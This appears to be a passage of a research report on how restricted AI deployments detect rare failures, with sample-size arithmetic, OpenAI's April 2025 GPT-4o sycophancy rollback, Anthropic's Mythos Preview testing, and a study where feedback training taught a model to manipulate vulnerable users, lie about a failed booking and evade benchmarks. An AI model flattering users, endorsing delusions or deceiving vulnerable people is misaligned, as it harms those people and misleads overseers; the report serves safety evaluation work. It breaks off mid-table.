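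Recognising a new kind of failure usually takes more than one example. The clearest published threshold for detecting one comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from two weeks in March 2026 for unfamiliar misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one example of a failure that occurs in about 1 in 233,000 conversations. But the researchers assumed that their audit would recognise a new type of failure only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. Being 95 percent sure of catching all ten required an expected 20 occurrences of each instead of three, which raised the threshold to about 1 in 35,000 conversations (0.00286 percent).

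The audit found no new types of failure. The threshold for how rare a failure it could detect assumes that it never misses a type that occurs ten times, and the researchers had only one earlier, fairly common failure to test it on. If the audit detected only one occurrence in ten, the threshold would be about 1 in 3,500.

### Noticing that a rate has doubled

A developer often knows that a failure exists and wants to know whether the new version has made it worse. Suppose the old version fails at rate p and the new one at 2p, and the developer examines n conversations with each. The expected counts are np and 2np. The difference between them is np, and chance makes that difference vary by about √(3np). To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the change, with the usual 5 percent risk of seeing a change that isn't there, the developer needs a difference about 2.8 times as large as its random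 variation:

np = 2.8 × √(3np), so n ≈ 24/p.

That is about eight times as many conversations as it takes to see one failure, and the developer needs them for each version. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs 2.4 million conversations per version. At 100,000 conversations a day, that takes 24 days if the monitor catches every failure and more than six years if it catches 1 percent of them. If the old version has been in wide use for so long that its failure rate is known almost exactly, the developer needs only about 10/p conversations with the new version. A restricted successor to a public model could benefit from such a baseline, but only if its users resemble the public. Detecting a small change takes far more conversations, about 1,650/p per version for a 10 percent rise.

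Williams and colleagues report that emotional reliance, which covers answers that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the user's relationship with the model, rose from 12.6 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. By the same calculation, detecting a rise of this size takes about 92,000 graded answers per version. A programme with 100,000 conversations a day could have detected it within a day by grading one answer from each. If it had relied on user reports instead, and 1 percent of cases were reported, it would have needed about three months.

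Answers that mirrored or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs were rarer, and their rate rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000. Confirming that change would take about 2.4 million answers per version, more than the 1.3 million conversations in the whole study. OpenAI's sample was therefore large enough to show the change in emotional reliance, but not to establish whether the model had become worse for people with delusions.

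These numbers are accurate only if the failure rate stays fixed within each version, and it doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Part of that variation may come from updates to OpenAI's system prompt. If the failure rate doubles over two weeks in a small programme, the cause could therefore be a change of season or of system prompt, neither of which the formula accounts for.

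### Many conversations from the same user

The formulas also assume that conversations are independent, but conversations with the same person resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike one user's conversations are. In Nam and colleagues' data, 372 users had about 17 conversations each. If ρ were 0.1, the 6,300 conversations would give about as much information as 2,400 independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, they would give about as much as 700.

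The correction matters more for a restricted programme, where a few people may use the model all day. If 5,000 users have 600 conversations each in a month, the total is 3 million, but with a ρ of 0.1 these provide only as much information as about 49,000 independent conversations. If 3 million people had one conversation each, the correction would not reduce the total.

Failures that only certain people bring out are the extreme case. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the combination of beliefs and habits that leads a model to confirm a delusion. A programme with 5,000 randomly chosen users has only a 39 percent chance of including at least one such person, however much they all talk to the model. For a 95 percent chance it needs about 30,000 users, because the rule of three here applies to the number of users, not conversations.

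### Harmful conversations before the alarm

A small deployment takes longer to reveal a failure, but it also does less harm each day. The calculation below, which is original to this report, compares these two effects directly. It resembles a model from drug safety. In *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992) calculated the chance of discovering a new side effect from the reporting rate, the number of patients treated, the strength of the link between drug and side effect, and how common the event is without the drug. They found that the chance of receiving a single report was generally low, as was the chance of being able to conclude that the link was more than coincidence.

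Suppose a developer acts once it has received k reports of the same failure. If each harmful conversation produces a report with probability s, it takes an average of 1/s harmful conversations to produce one report, and k/s to produce the k reports that make the developer act. This average doesn't depend on the failure rate or the number of conversations a day, so it is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a billion.

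The size of the deployment determines how long the alarm takes and how much harm follows while the developer responds. With V conversations a day, there are pV harmful ones a day, so the alarm takes k/(psV) days. If the response takes R days, another pVR harmful conversations occur in that time, and the total is

k/s + pVR.

Take a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a sensitivity of 1 percent, an alarm at the fifth report and a three-day response.

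| Conversations a day | Harmful conversations a day | Time to the alarm | Harmful conversations before the alarm | During the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 1 | 500 days | 500 | 3 | 503 |
| 10 million | 100 | 5 days | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | half a day | 500 | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The 500 is an average. In about nine cases out of ten the true number would lie between 200 and 900.

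In this example, restriction prevents about 3,000 harmful conversations that would have occurred during the response. The 500 that occur before the alarm still occur, but over more than a year. Below about 17 million conversations a day, most of the harm comes before the alarm, and better detection reduces it most. Above that volume, most of the harm comes during the response. At 100 million conversations a day, responding in one day instead of three prevents 2,000 harmful conversations, while raising sensitivity tenfold prevents 450.

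The reduction in harm also disappears if the developer widens access before the alarm. In 90 days, the smallest deployment in the table has 90 harmful conversations and on average 0.9 reports, and the chance of a fifth report is about 0.2 percent. If the developer then opens the model to 100 million conversations a day and keeps counting from the earlier reports, the alarm still comes after about 500 harmful conversations in all, and another 3,000 follow. The total is again about 3,500, so the restriction has only delayed the harm. If the developer instead retires the model after 90 days, the total stops at 90, but nobody has learned of the failure and the successor may have it too.

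The result assumes a constant failure rate, independent reports and equal sensitivity in deployments of every size. The first assumption matters least. If the failure rate p drifts, the time to the alarm changes, but each harmful conversation still has the same chance of producing a report, so the average number of harmful conversations before the alarm is still k/s. Independence is more doubtful. One persistent user could send all five reports, or a newspaper story could prompt hundreds of people to look through their old chats. Either way, the fifth report would come sooner than the formula predicts.

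Real developers also receive mistaken complaints, and in a large deployment five of those could arrive within hours. Drug regulators face the same problem. According to *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs*, the usual criteria for a warning signal require at least three cases and more reports than the pattern for other drugs would predict. Suppose mistaken complaints are as common as true reports, at 1 in 10 million conversations each, and the developer already knows the usual rate of mistaken ones. The new failure then doubles the rate of complaints, and noticing that takes about 100 million conversations. About 1,000 of those conversations are harmful, again regardless of the deployment's size. The large deployment reaches 100 million conversations in a day, while the small one takes nearly three years.

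The number of reports also doesn't show how common a failure is, because we can estimate only the product of p and s from reports. Five complaints could come from five harmful conversations or from five thousand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators advise against calculating the frequency of a side effect from voluntary reports.

### Reading a small deployment more closely

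Equal sensitivity is the assumption a developer can do most to change. In the example, the small deployment has one harmful conversation a day. If its developer reads the conversations closely enough to recognise half the failures, the alarm comes after ten days and ten harmful conversations, instead of 500 days and 500 harmful conversations. Three more occur while the developer responds, which brings the total to 13, compared with 3,500 for the large deployment that relies on complaints.

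Close reading can make up for low sensitivity, but not for a very small number of conversations. Even if reviewers catch every failure, a restricted deployment with one harmful conversation a day takes five days to produce five of them. That is ten times as long as the large deployment needs to detect five with 1 percent sensitivity. If the failure rate is 1 in 10 million, the restricted deployment takes 500 days.

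Finding failures also takes a lot of work. In the small deployment, a monitor with 99 percent specificity would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day for one harmful conversation. Reading them at a minute each would take almost 17 hours. The developer may also be unable to read some conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Partner programmes consist largely of business customers, so a developer that applied the same exclusions might be unable to read most of a programme's conversations.

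A developer of a widely used model could read a random 100,000 conversations a day just as closely. If users complain about the failure at the 1 percent rate, the reading adds little, because the developer learns of the failure from their reports in half a day. If they never complain, as may often be the case with flattery, the developer depends on its readers and needs the same ten days as it would with the small deployment. The large deployment produces 10,000 harmful conversations in those ten days and another 3,000 while the developer responds, a total of 13,000 compared with 13 in the small deployment. For a failure that only trained readers recognise, a restricted deployment whose users resemble the public therefore gives the developer the same information with one-thousandth of the harm.

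## What did the GPT-4o update of April 2025 show?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after about four days because it made ChatGPT flatter people too heavily. A small group of test users had liked the update, but the public found the problem within days. The details of the episode support broad deployment less than this summary suggests, although advocates can cite the public's quick discovery as a success.

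### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished on 25 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that complaints began right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying examples from users, including praise for a decision to stop taking medication and an hour-long conversation in which the model began to insist that the user was a messenger from God.

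OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. OpenAI didn't say how many of them had used the update, but one in five would be 100 million.

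Later work suggests that a system prompt is a reasonable stopgap but causes other failures. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them fail more often in scenarios where the user deserved some validation. About half of these new failures were severe.

### Why the model began to flatter

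When OpenAI trains a model on scored answers, it combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had assessed each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

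A small shift in the weights given to reward signals can produce a large change in a model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points above the candid one. If the primary signal has 90 percent of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10 percent, the candid answer wins by 0.9 to 0.3. If the split changes to 70 and 30 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

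Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Other causes may have contributed. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it found no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause mattered, because OpenAI has published only summaries.

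### The checks before release

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions without involving users. The results on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. None of the tests that could influence the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of the launch process. Its written rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

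Ten days before the release, OpenAI had also removed "mass manipulation" from its framework for assessing risks before deployment, according to Georgetown Law. That framework covers severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so keeping the category would probably not have stopped an update that praised bad business ideas.

OpenAI next ran an A/B test, in which some users receive a new version while others keep the current one. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A handful of candidates reached this stage, including one that staff called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

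Expert testers were less happy with the update. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the model at length in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, that others were more concerned about tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy.

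The two versions differ on how precisely staff had identified the problem, but in both, OpenAI had a warning before the launch. The company had to choose between its testers' impressions and the good results of the A/B test. It launched the update, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

### Would a larger test have caught the flattery?

OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle or emerging problems that its evaluations miss, which favours broad deployment. A larger audience contains more people who will complain publicly. Suppose one user in 100,000 publishes a striking example of a model's flattery. A test with 100,000 users produces one such post, which the company could easily dismiss as a fluke. A release to 100 million produces a thousand, and readers can try the same question on the model themselves.

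But the A/B test missed the flattery because it measured whether users liked the model, and they did. Testing more users would only have measured that approval more precisely. Suppose users prefer the new version's answers in 52 percent of comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the developer can't be sure that users prefer it at all. With a million, the margin is 0.1 points, so the developer can be almost certain that users prefer the flattering version and would be more confident in launching it.

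OpenAI had rewarded the model in training for earning thumbs-up clicks, and the test also used thumbs-up clicks to judge whether the new version was an improvement. If the model had learned to win clicks by flattery, the flattery would have raised its score. The test could not reveal flattery already present in the comparison version, because it measured only the difference between the two versions.

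OpenAI's test probably included enough conversations to reveal the flattery. HH flattered people often enough for users to notice within hours. If it did so in even 1 conversation in 100, a reviewer who read 300 randomly chosen conversations would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing an example. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its test, but a test that could compare how often users came back must have included far more than 300 conversations.

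Sample size matters more for rare and dangerous answers, such as those that confirm a delusion, because a small test group may include few of the people who prompt them. A group ten times larger would have included more of these people, but OpenAI would still have had to look for such answers. At that time, its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

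OpenAI would almost certainly still have launched HH if it had used the same measures with ten times as many test users. It would probably have found the problem with the users it had if someone had graded their conversations for sycophancy. It could also have stopped the launch without more data by giving its testers' objections more weight. OpenAI therefore missed the flattery mainly because of what it measured and how it weighed those objections, so the case is weak evidence that a model needs hundreds of millions of users before its flaws show.

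The testers' warning looks stronger in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and nobody outside the company knows how often testers had objected to versions that turned out well. If they had objected to most of them, blocking every launch they objected to would have held back most of the good updates. But OpenAI could have read a few hundred conversations before deciding, which would have taken little effort and would have shown whether the testers were right.

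A much smaller study from the same period shows how much the choice of measure matters. In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. By OpenAI's usage figures, which covered a vastly larger group, these same users would have counted as a success. The study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But it gave OpenAI a reason to investigate, and the researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI did not adopt the suggestion until months later.

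### Changes to the launch process

Most of the changes that OpenAI promised on 2 May concern what it measures and who can stop a launch. It said that it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good
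- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which users volunteer to try a model and comment on it before launch
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI had also promised in its earlier account to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The alpha phase is a form of restricted access. It could reveal more than the April A/B test without involving more users, because volunteers know they are testing something and can describe what bothers them, though those who enjoy flattery may not mention it.

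OpenAI's commitment to let qualitative evidence block a launch would have covered the April case, but it is hard for outsiders to know whether the company has kept it. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for independent verification. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

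Even a sycophancy evaluation can miss the problem if it scores only a model's first reply. In *FIGS*, 94 percent of the sycophantic failures, and 99 percent of the most severe ones, came after the first reply.

### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. It was more balanced than HH, but it was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who identify it as a version from late March known internally as GG. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying". In his post on X, he blamed "the last couple of" updates, and so included GG. OpenAI still kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

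VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly* reports that OpenAI moved everyone to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had remained ChatGPT's default until then, for 100 days after the rollback, whereas HH was in use for about four days. If OpenAI kept GG or something like it in use for those 100 days, and the number of users stayed the same, GG would have caused as much total harm as HH if it did only 4 percent as much harm per day.

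Wide use did produce an early warning about the milder problem. In March, Altman and other executives received an influx of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the emails came from enthusiasts, and a company that counted satisfied users would have had little reason to treat them as reports of a fault. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems presented staff with work on protecting vulnerable users. OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, in August, about five months after the emails.

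The quick discovery of HH is therefore a poor guide to how fast broad deployment usually reveals sycophancy. HH was a sudden and comical change that users could compare with the previous week's model, while GG's flattery was milder and many people enjoyed it. OpenAI also caused some of the delay by choosing to keep the March version after learning that it was too flattering. Broad deployment had given the company some of the information it needed, but hundreds of millions of people kept using the model in the meantime.

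Some users kept access to GPT-4o until February 2026 and remained attached to it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model as OpenAI retired it.

### Evidence of harm

Later tests leave little doubt that GPT-4o was unusually likely to go along with delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested several OpenAI models for behaviours linked to delusions. The figures below are percentages.

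| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Ascribed grand significance | Facilitated self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 38.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

OpenAI released several versions under the name GPT-4o, so these results are better evidence about the model in general than about the April update. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI launched eleven days before that update, did almost as badly. This suggests the problem was much broader than one mistake with thumbs-up data. The results for GPT-5.4 show that it was also fixable.

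How often a model endorses delusions doesn't show how many people it harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The true number of cases is probably higher, since these are only the ones reporters could find. But the count doesn't show that the chatbot caused the crises, or which version of GPT-4o each person was using. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

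Families suing OpenAI make much stronger claims, which the company disputes, and several concern deaths long after the rollback. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, say ChatGPT coached him to combine kratom and Xanax on 31 May 2025. Kristie Carrier says her daughter Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times before she died on 2 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died in February 2026, say GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT the day after her death.

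In the Nelson and Wan cases, OpenAI has pointed out that the model is no longer available, but that doesn't show whether it was safe when they used it. In an earlier case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

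Courts have so far ruled mainly on procedure. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California, in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), grouped 12 cases so that one judge could manage them. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge let another case proceed, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it improperly duplicated one in a state court. That case was brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Neither ruling decided whether ChatGPT had caused a death.

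The number of cases has kept growing, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states present the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The April update alone doesn't establish that intent, since a badly weighted reward, which is OpenAI's explanation, would produce the same behaviour. Internal documents could help show which explanation is right, and the families' lawyers expect to obtain terabytes of data from the company.

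## Which users and uses does a restricted deployment leave out?

GPT-4o's most dangerous answers came in conversations about medication, delusions and personal crises. Even a large restricted deployment may contain hardly any such conversations, because partners and staff mostly use a new model for technical work. Manipulation is more common in personal advice, health, belief and companionship, in long conversations, and when users are lonely or unwell. On Claude, potentially distorting conversations were at least eight times as common when people discussed relationships as when they discussed software development.

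A restricted deployment creates what statisticians call a selection effect, because the way people enter the sample is related to what the sample is supposed to measure. An AI developer worried about hacking chooses partners based on the code they maintain, and engineers at those companies rarely use a work security tool to ask for personal advice, such as whether to leave a marriage.

### Coding conversations and relationship conversations

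In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 25 percent of conversations about relationships. At that rate, 10,000 such conversations would contain 2,500 cases. The study gives no rate for coding, but if it were 1 in 10,000, a million coding conversations would contain 100 cases. The million coding conversations would contain more cases than the 10,000 relationship conversations only if the coding rate were above 0.25 percent.

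Models can also defer to mistaken users when helping with programming. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model occasionally accepting a user's wrong explanation of a bug. In one case, it kept checking whether a file had synced after it had already seen that the real problem was a wrong filename. But a reviewer could not learn from a thousand examples like this how often the model hears one side of a quarrel and assures someone that their partner is manipulating them.

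Coding conversations would be more informative if sycophancy were a general tendency, and there is some evidence that it is. When Anthropic trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios, sycophancy also fell in other areas of personal guidance, although Anthropic can't say how much of the fall was due to that training. But situations that provoke sycophancy are more common in some areas than in others. Users pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of relationship conversations, against an average of 15 percent in other areas of guidance, and Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back as when they didn't (18 percent and 9 percent).

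The usage mix matters even more for rare failures. Suppose a model confirms a paranoid belief in 1 in 1,000 relationship conversations and 1 in 10 million coding conversations. The 10,000 relationship conversations would contain about ten cases, while the million coding conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of containing any.

A public deployment receives relationship conversations in ordinary use. About 0.7 percent of the conversations in Anthropic's sample asked for guidance on a relationship, and at that rate 1.4 million conversations would include about 10,000 of them. If the share in a partner programme is 1 in 10,000, the programme would need 100 million conversations to include as many.

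### Who used Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In April, Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations could use the model to scan and secure their own systems and open-source code. On 2 June, Anthropic announced it was extending the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. These organisations also joined to protect their software, so adding healthcare organisations did not extend access to patients.

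The programme had few members, but they may have used the model heavily. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, which suggests a great deal of scanning. Much of this work involved no one the model could flatter. According to Anthropic's system card, the model was most useful when people gave it a task and left it to work for hours, and its benefits were less clear when they worked alongside it. A thousand unattended sessions might appear in a log as a thousand conversations, even if an engineer read only the final reports.

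Anthropic expected comparatively few users to have emotional or personal conversations with the model, and wrote that the limited release significantly reduced the risks of manipulation and sycophancy. Fewer such conversations do expose fewer people to these risks, but they also mean that the programme could provide little evidence about how the model treats people who confide in it.

### The evidence on sycophancy and wellbeing

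Anthropic therefore relied mainly on tests, and says it assessed Mythos Preview to the standard it uses for a full public release. In its automated audit, two investigator models each worked through about 1,150 scenarios, mostly handwritten by staff, playing the user and sometimes the surrounding computer system. A judge model then scored Mythos Preview on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, encouragement of delusions and support for the user's independence. These scores contributed to Anthropic's judgment that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model to date.

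An earlier version also did well in Petri, an open-source audit, with models from three companies as graders, which reduces the worry that Claude models were grading one another generously. The simulated users are still not representative, because the scenarios include only the kinds of people and trouble that their writers thought of.

In Anthropic's simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos Preview behaved appropriately throughout in 94 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement is convincing, but the margins of error, 7 and 14 points, imply only about 45 conversations per model. Even if all 45 had gone well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 15, by the rule of three.

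The system card also reports that staff frequently called Mythos Preview the least sycophantic model they had worked with. The model wrote that summary itself, after Anthropic gave it access to internal discussions about it and asked it to describe its own behaviour. Other staff compared its personal advice to that of a trusted friend. Anthropic presents these remarks as illustrations, not formal evidence, which is sensible because people who enjoy talking to a model are poorly placed to notice subtle flattery. In one exchange, after a long conversation about a personal problem, the model wrote that it might be "too satisfying as a diary" and lead the user to put off a conversation they needed to have. Anthropic would have had to follow ordinary users for some time to find out whether this happens.

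The only evidence from ordinary people's conversations came from earlier, public models. Anthropic used patterns from relationship conversations on Claude.ai to write training scenarios for Mythos Preview, and built its stress test from conversations users had shared through the feedback button. This partly made up for the new model's narrow use, but a company without a popular older model would not have had this information. The stress test used only conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, so it could not reveal new failures in situations those models had handled well.

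A clearer example of a narrow deployment missing a problem comes from inside Anthropic. The small group that carried out the 24-hour review before wider internal use found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour, reckless actions in pursuit of a user's task, appeared only in wider internal use. Anthropic says the review missed it because the behaviour was rare, the short test encouraged staff to look for blatant failures, and a small group could not provide the variety of settings in which the model was later used. Recklessness is a different problem from manipulation, but a narrow deployment could miss manipulation for the same reasons. Extending access to the rest of the company was enough to expose the reckless behaviour, without a public release.

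### What Fable 5 adds

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Anthropic's system card rates the new model slightly behind Mythos Preview on broad measures of alignment. It also reports some worse answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic found these in pre-release tests and says changes to claude.ai's system prompt largely dealt with them.

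A fix in claude.ai's system prompt protects only people who use the model through that website. Someone who talks to Fable 5 in another company's app gets that company's instructions instead. In Anthropic's broader test of harmful requests, which covers misuse as well as wellbeing, Fable 5 failed about 3.1 percent of the time without a system prompt and 1.5 percent under claude.ai's settings. A full account of how people use a model therefore has to include which products they use it through.

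The system cards can't show whether broad release exposed manipulation problems that the partner programme missed, because they describe the models before the public used them. Anthropic found the worse answers about self-harm without the public's help, so broad release did not expose them. Their discovery is modest evidence that tests can cover some of what partners leave out.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are well suited to a direct comparison because two very different groups used the same model. Anthropic could apply one grader to conversations from both groups and compare the results topic by topic. Even a small number of personal conversations from the partners would be useful. With 200 about relationships, Anthropic could estimate a sycophancy rate of 25 percent to within about 6 points. Detecting failures that occur in only 1 in 1,000 relationship conversations would take about 3,000 of them.

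A comparison over time would be harder to interpret, because a change in complaints between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, could reflect a change in the model or in the people using it. The US government also issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and any interruption in use would leave a gap in the record of complaints.

### When a model flatters only some users

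A restricted deployment is most misleading if the people it leaves out are the only ones the model manipulates. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) showed how training could produce such a model. They had a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users and collected positive and negative ratings. They then trained the model towards the positively rated answers and repeated the process.

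The first experiments assumed that every user could be won over by harmful means. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. In another setting, where a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic. Only 2 percent of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The background text described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the text did not call the gameable users gullible, so it could identify them from other cues.

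The training method can have this effect without anyone intending to exploit users. Sound advice gets the highest ratings from 98 percent of users, while the other 2 percent prefer harmful encouragement. A model that can tell the groups apart therefore gets the best ratings by giving sound advice to the first group and harmful encouragement to the second.

Average scores can hide this behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model fails in 1.8 percent of its conversations with every user, while another fails in 90 percent of its conversations with the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable and never with anyone else. Both have an average failure rate of 1.8 percent. Suppose each model is then released only to 100 security engineers, from a profession in which 1 person in 500 is vulnerable. There is an 82 percent chance that none of the 100 is vulnerable. The second model would then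 have a perfect record, and the developer would prefer it even though it fails in most conversations with vulnerable people.

Standard tests had the same weakness in the experiment. With 2 percent of users gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking. In the therapy setting, model judges could recognise the blatant cases, but only if they read conversations like those in training, including those with gameable users. A partner programme without such users would not produce these cases for the judges to detect.

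The experiment used simulated users whose vulnerability was written into the text, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models are thought to have. Williams, Carroll and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small group of real users gives such feedback. That seems plausible, but a real person's vulnerability may be much harder to infer from what they type.

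Evidence since 2024 supports parts of the mechanism, but none of it shows that a deployed model learned to single out gullible people. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that rewarding thumbs-up clicks can contribute to flattery in a real product, but it flattered people so generally that the public noticed within days. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations on Claude earned more approval than average. Anthropic found that Claude gives way more often under pushback, which shows a deployed model treating users differently, but Anthropic attributes this to Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic, together with hearing only one side of a story.

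### Recruiting the missing users

A developer can change the usage mix that its partners bring by inviting people who want relationship advice, speak other languages or talk to chatbots for hours, while keeping the total number of users small. It can oversample these groups, including more of them than their share of the public. It then corrects the overall failure rate by reweighting, which means counting each conversation from those groups for less.

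Suppose 1 percent of public conversations are about relationships, and the model fails in 5 percent of those and 0.05 percent of the rest. The public failure rate is then about 0.1 percent. The table compares two samples of 10,000 conversations.

| | Random sample | Half about relationships |
|---|---|---|
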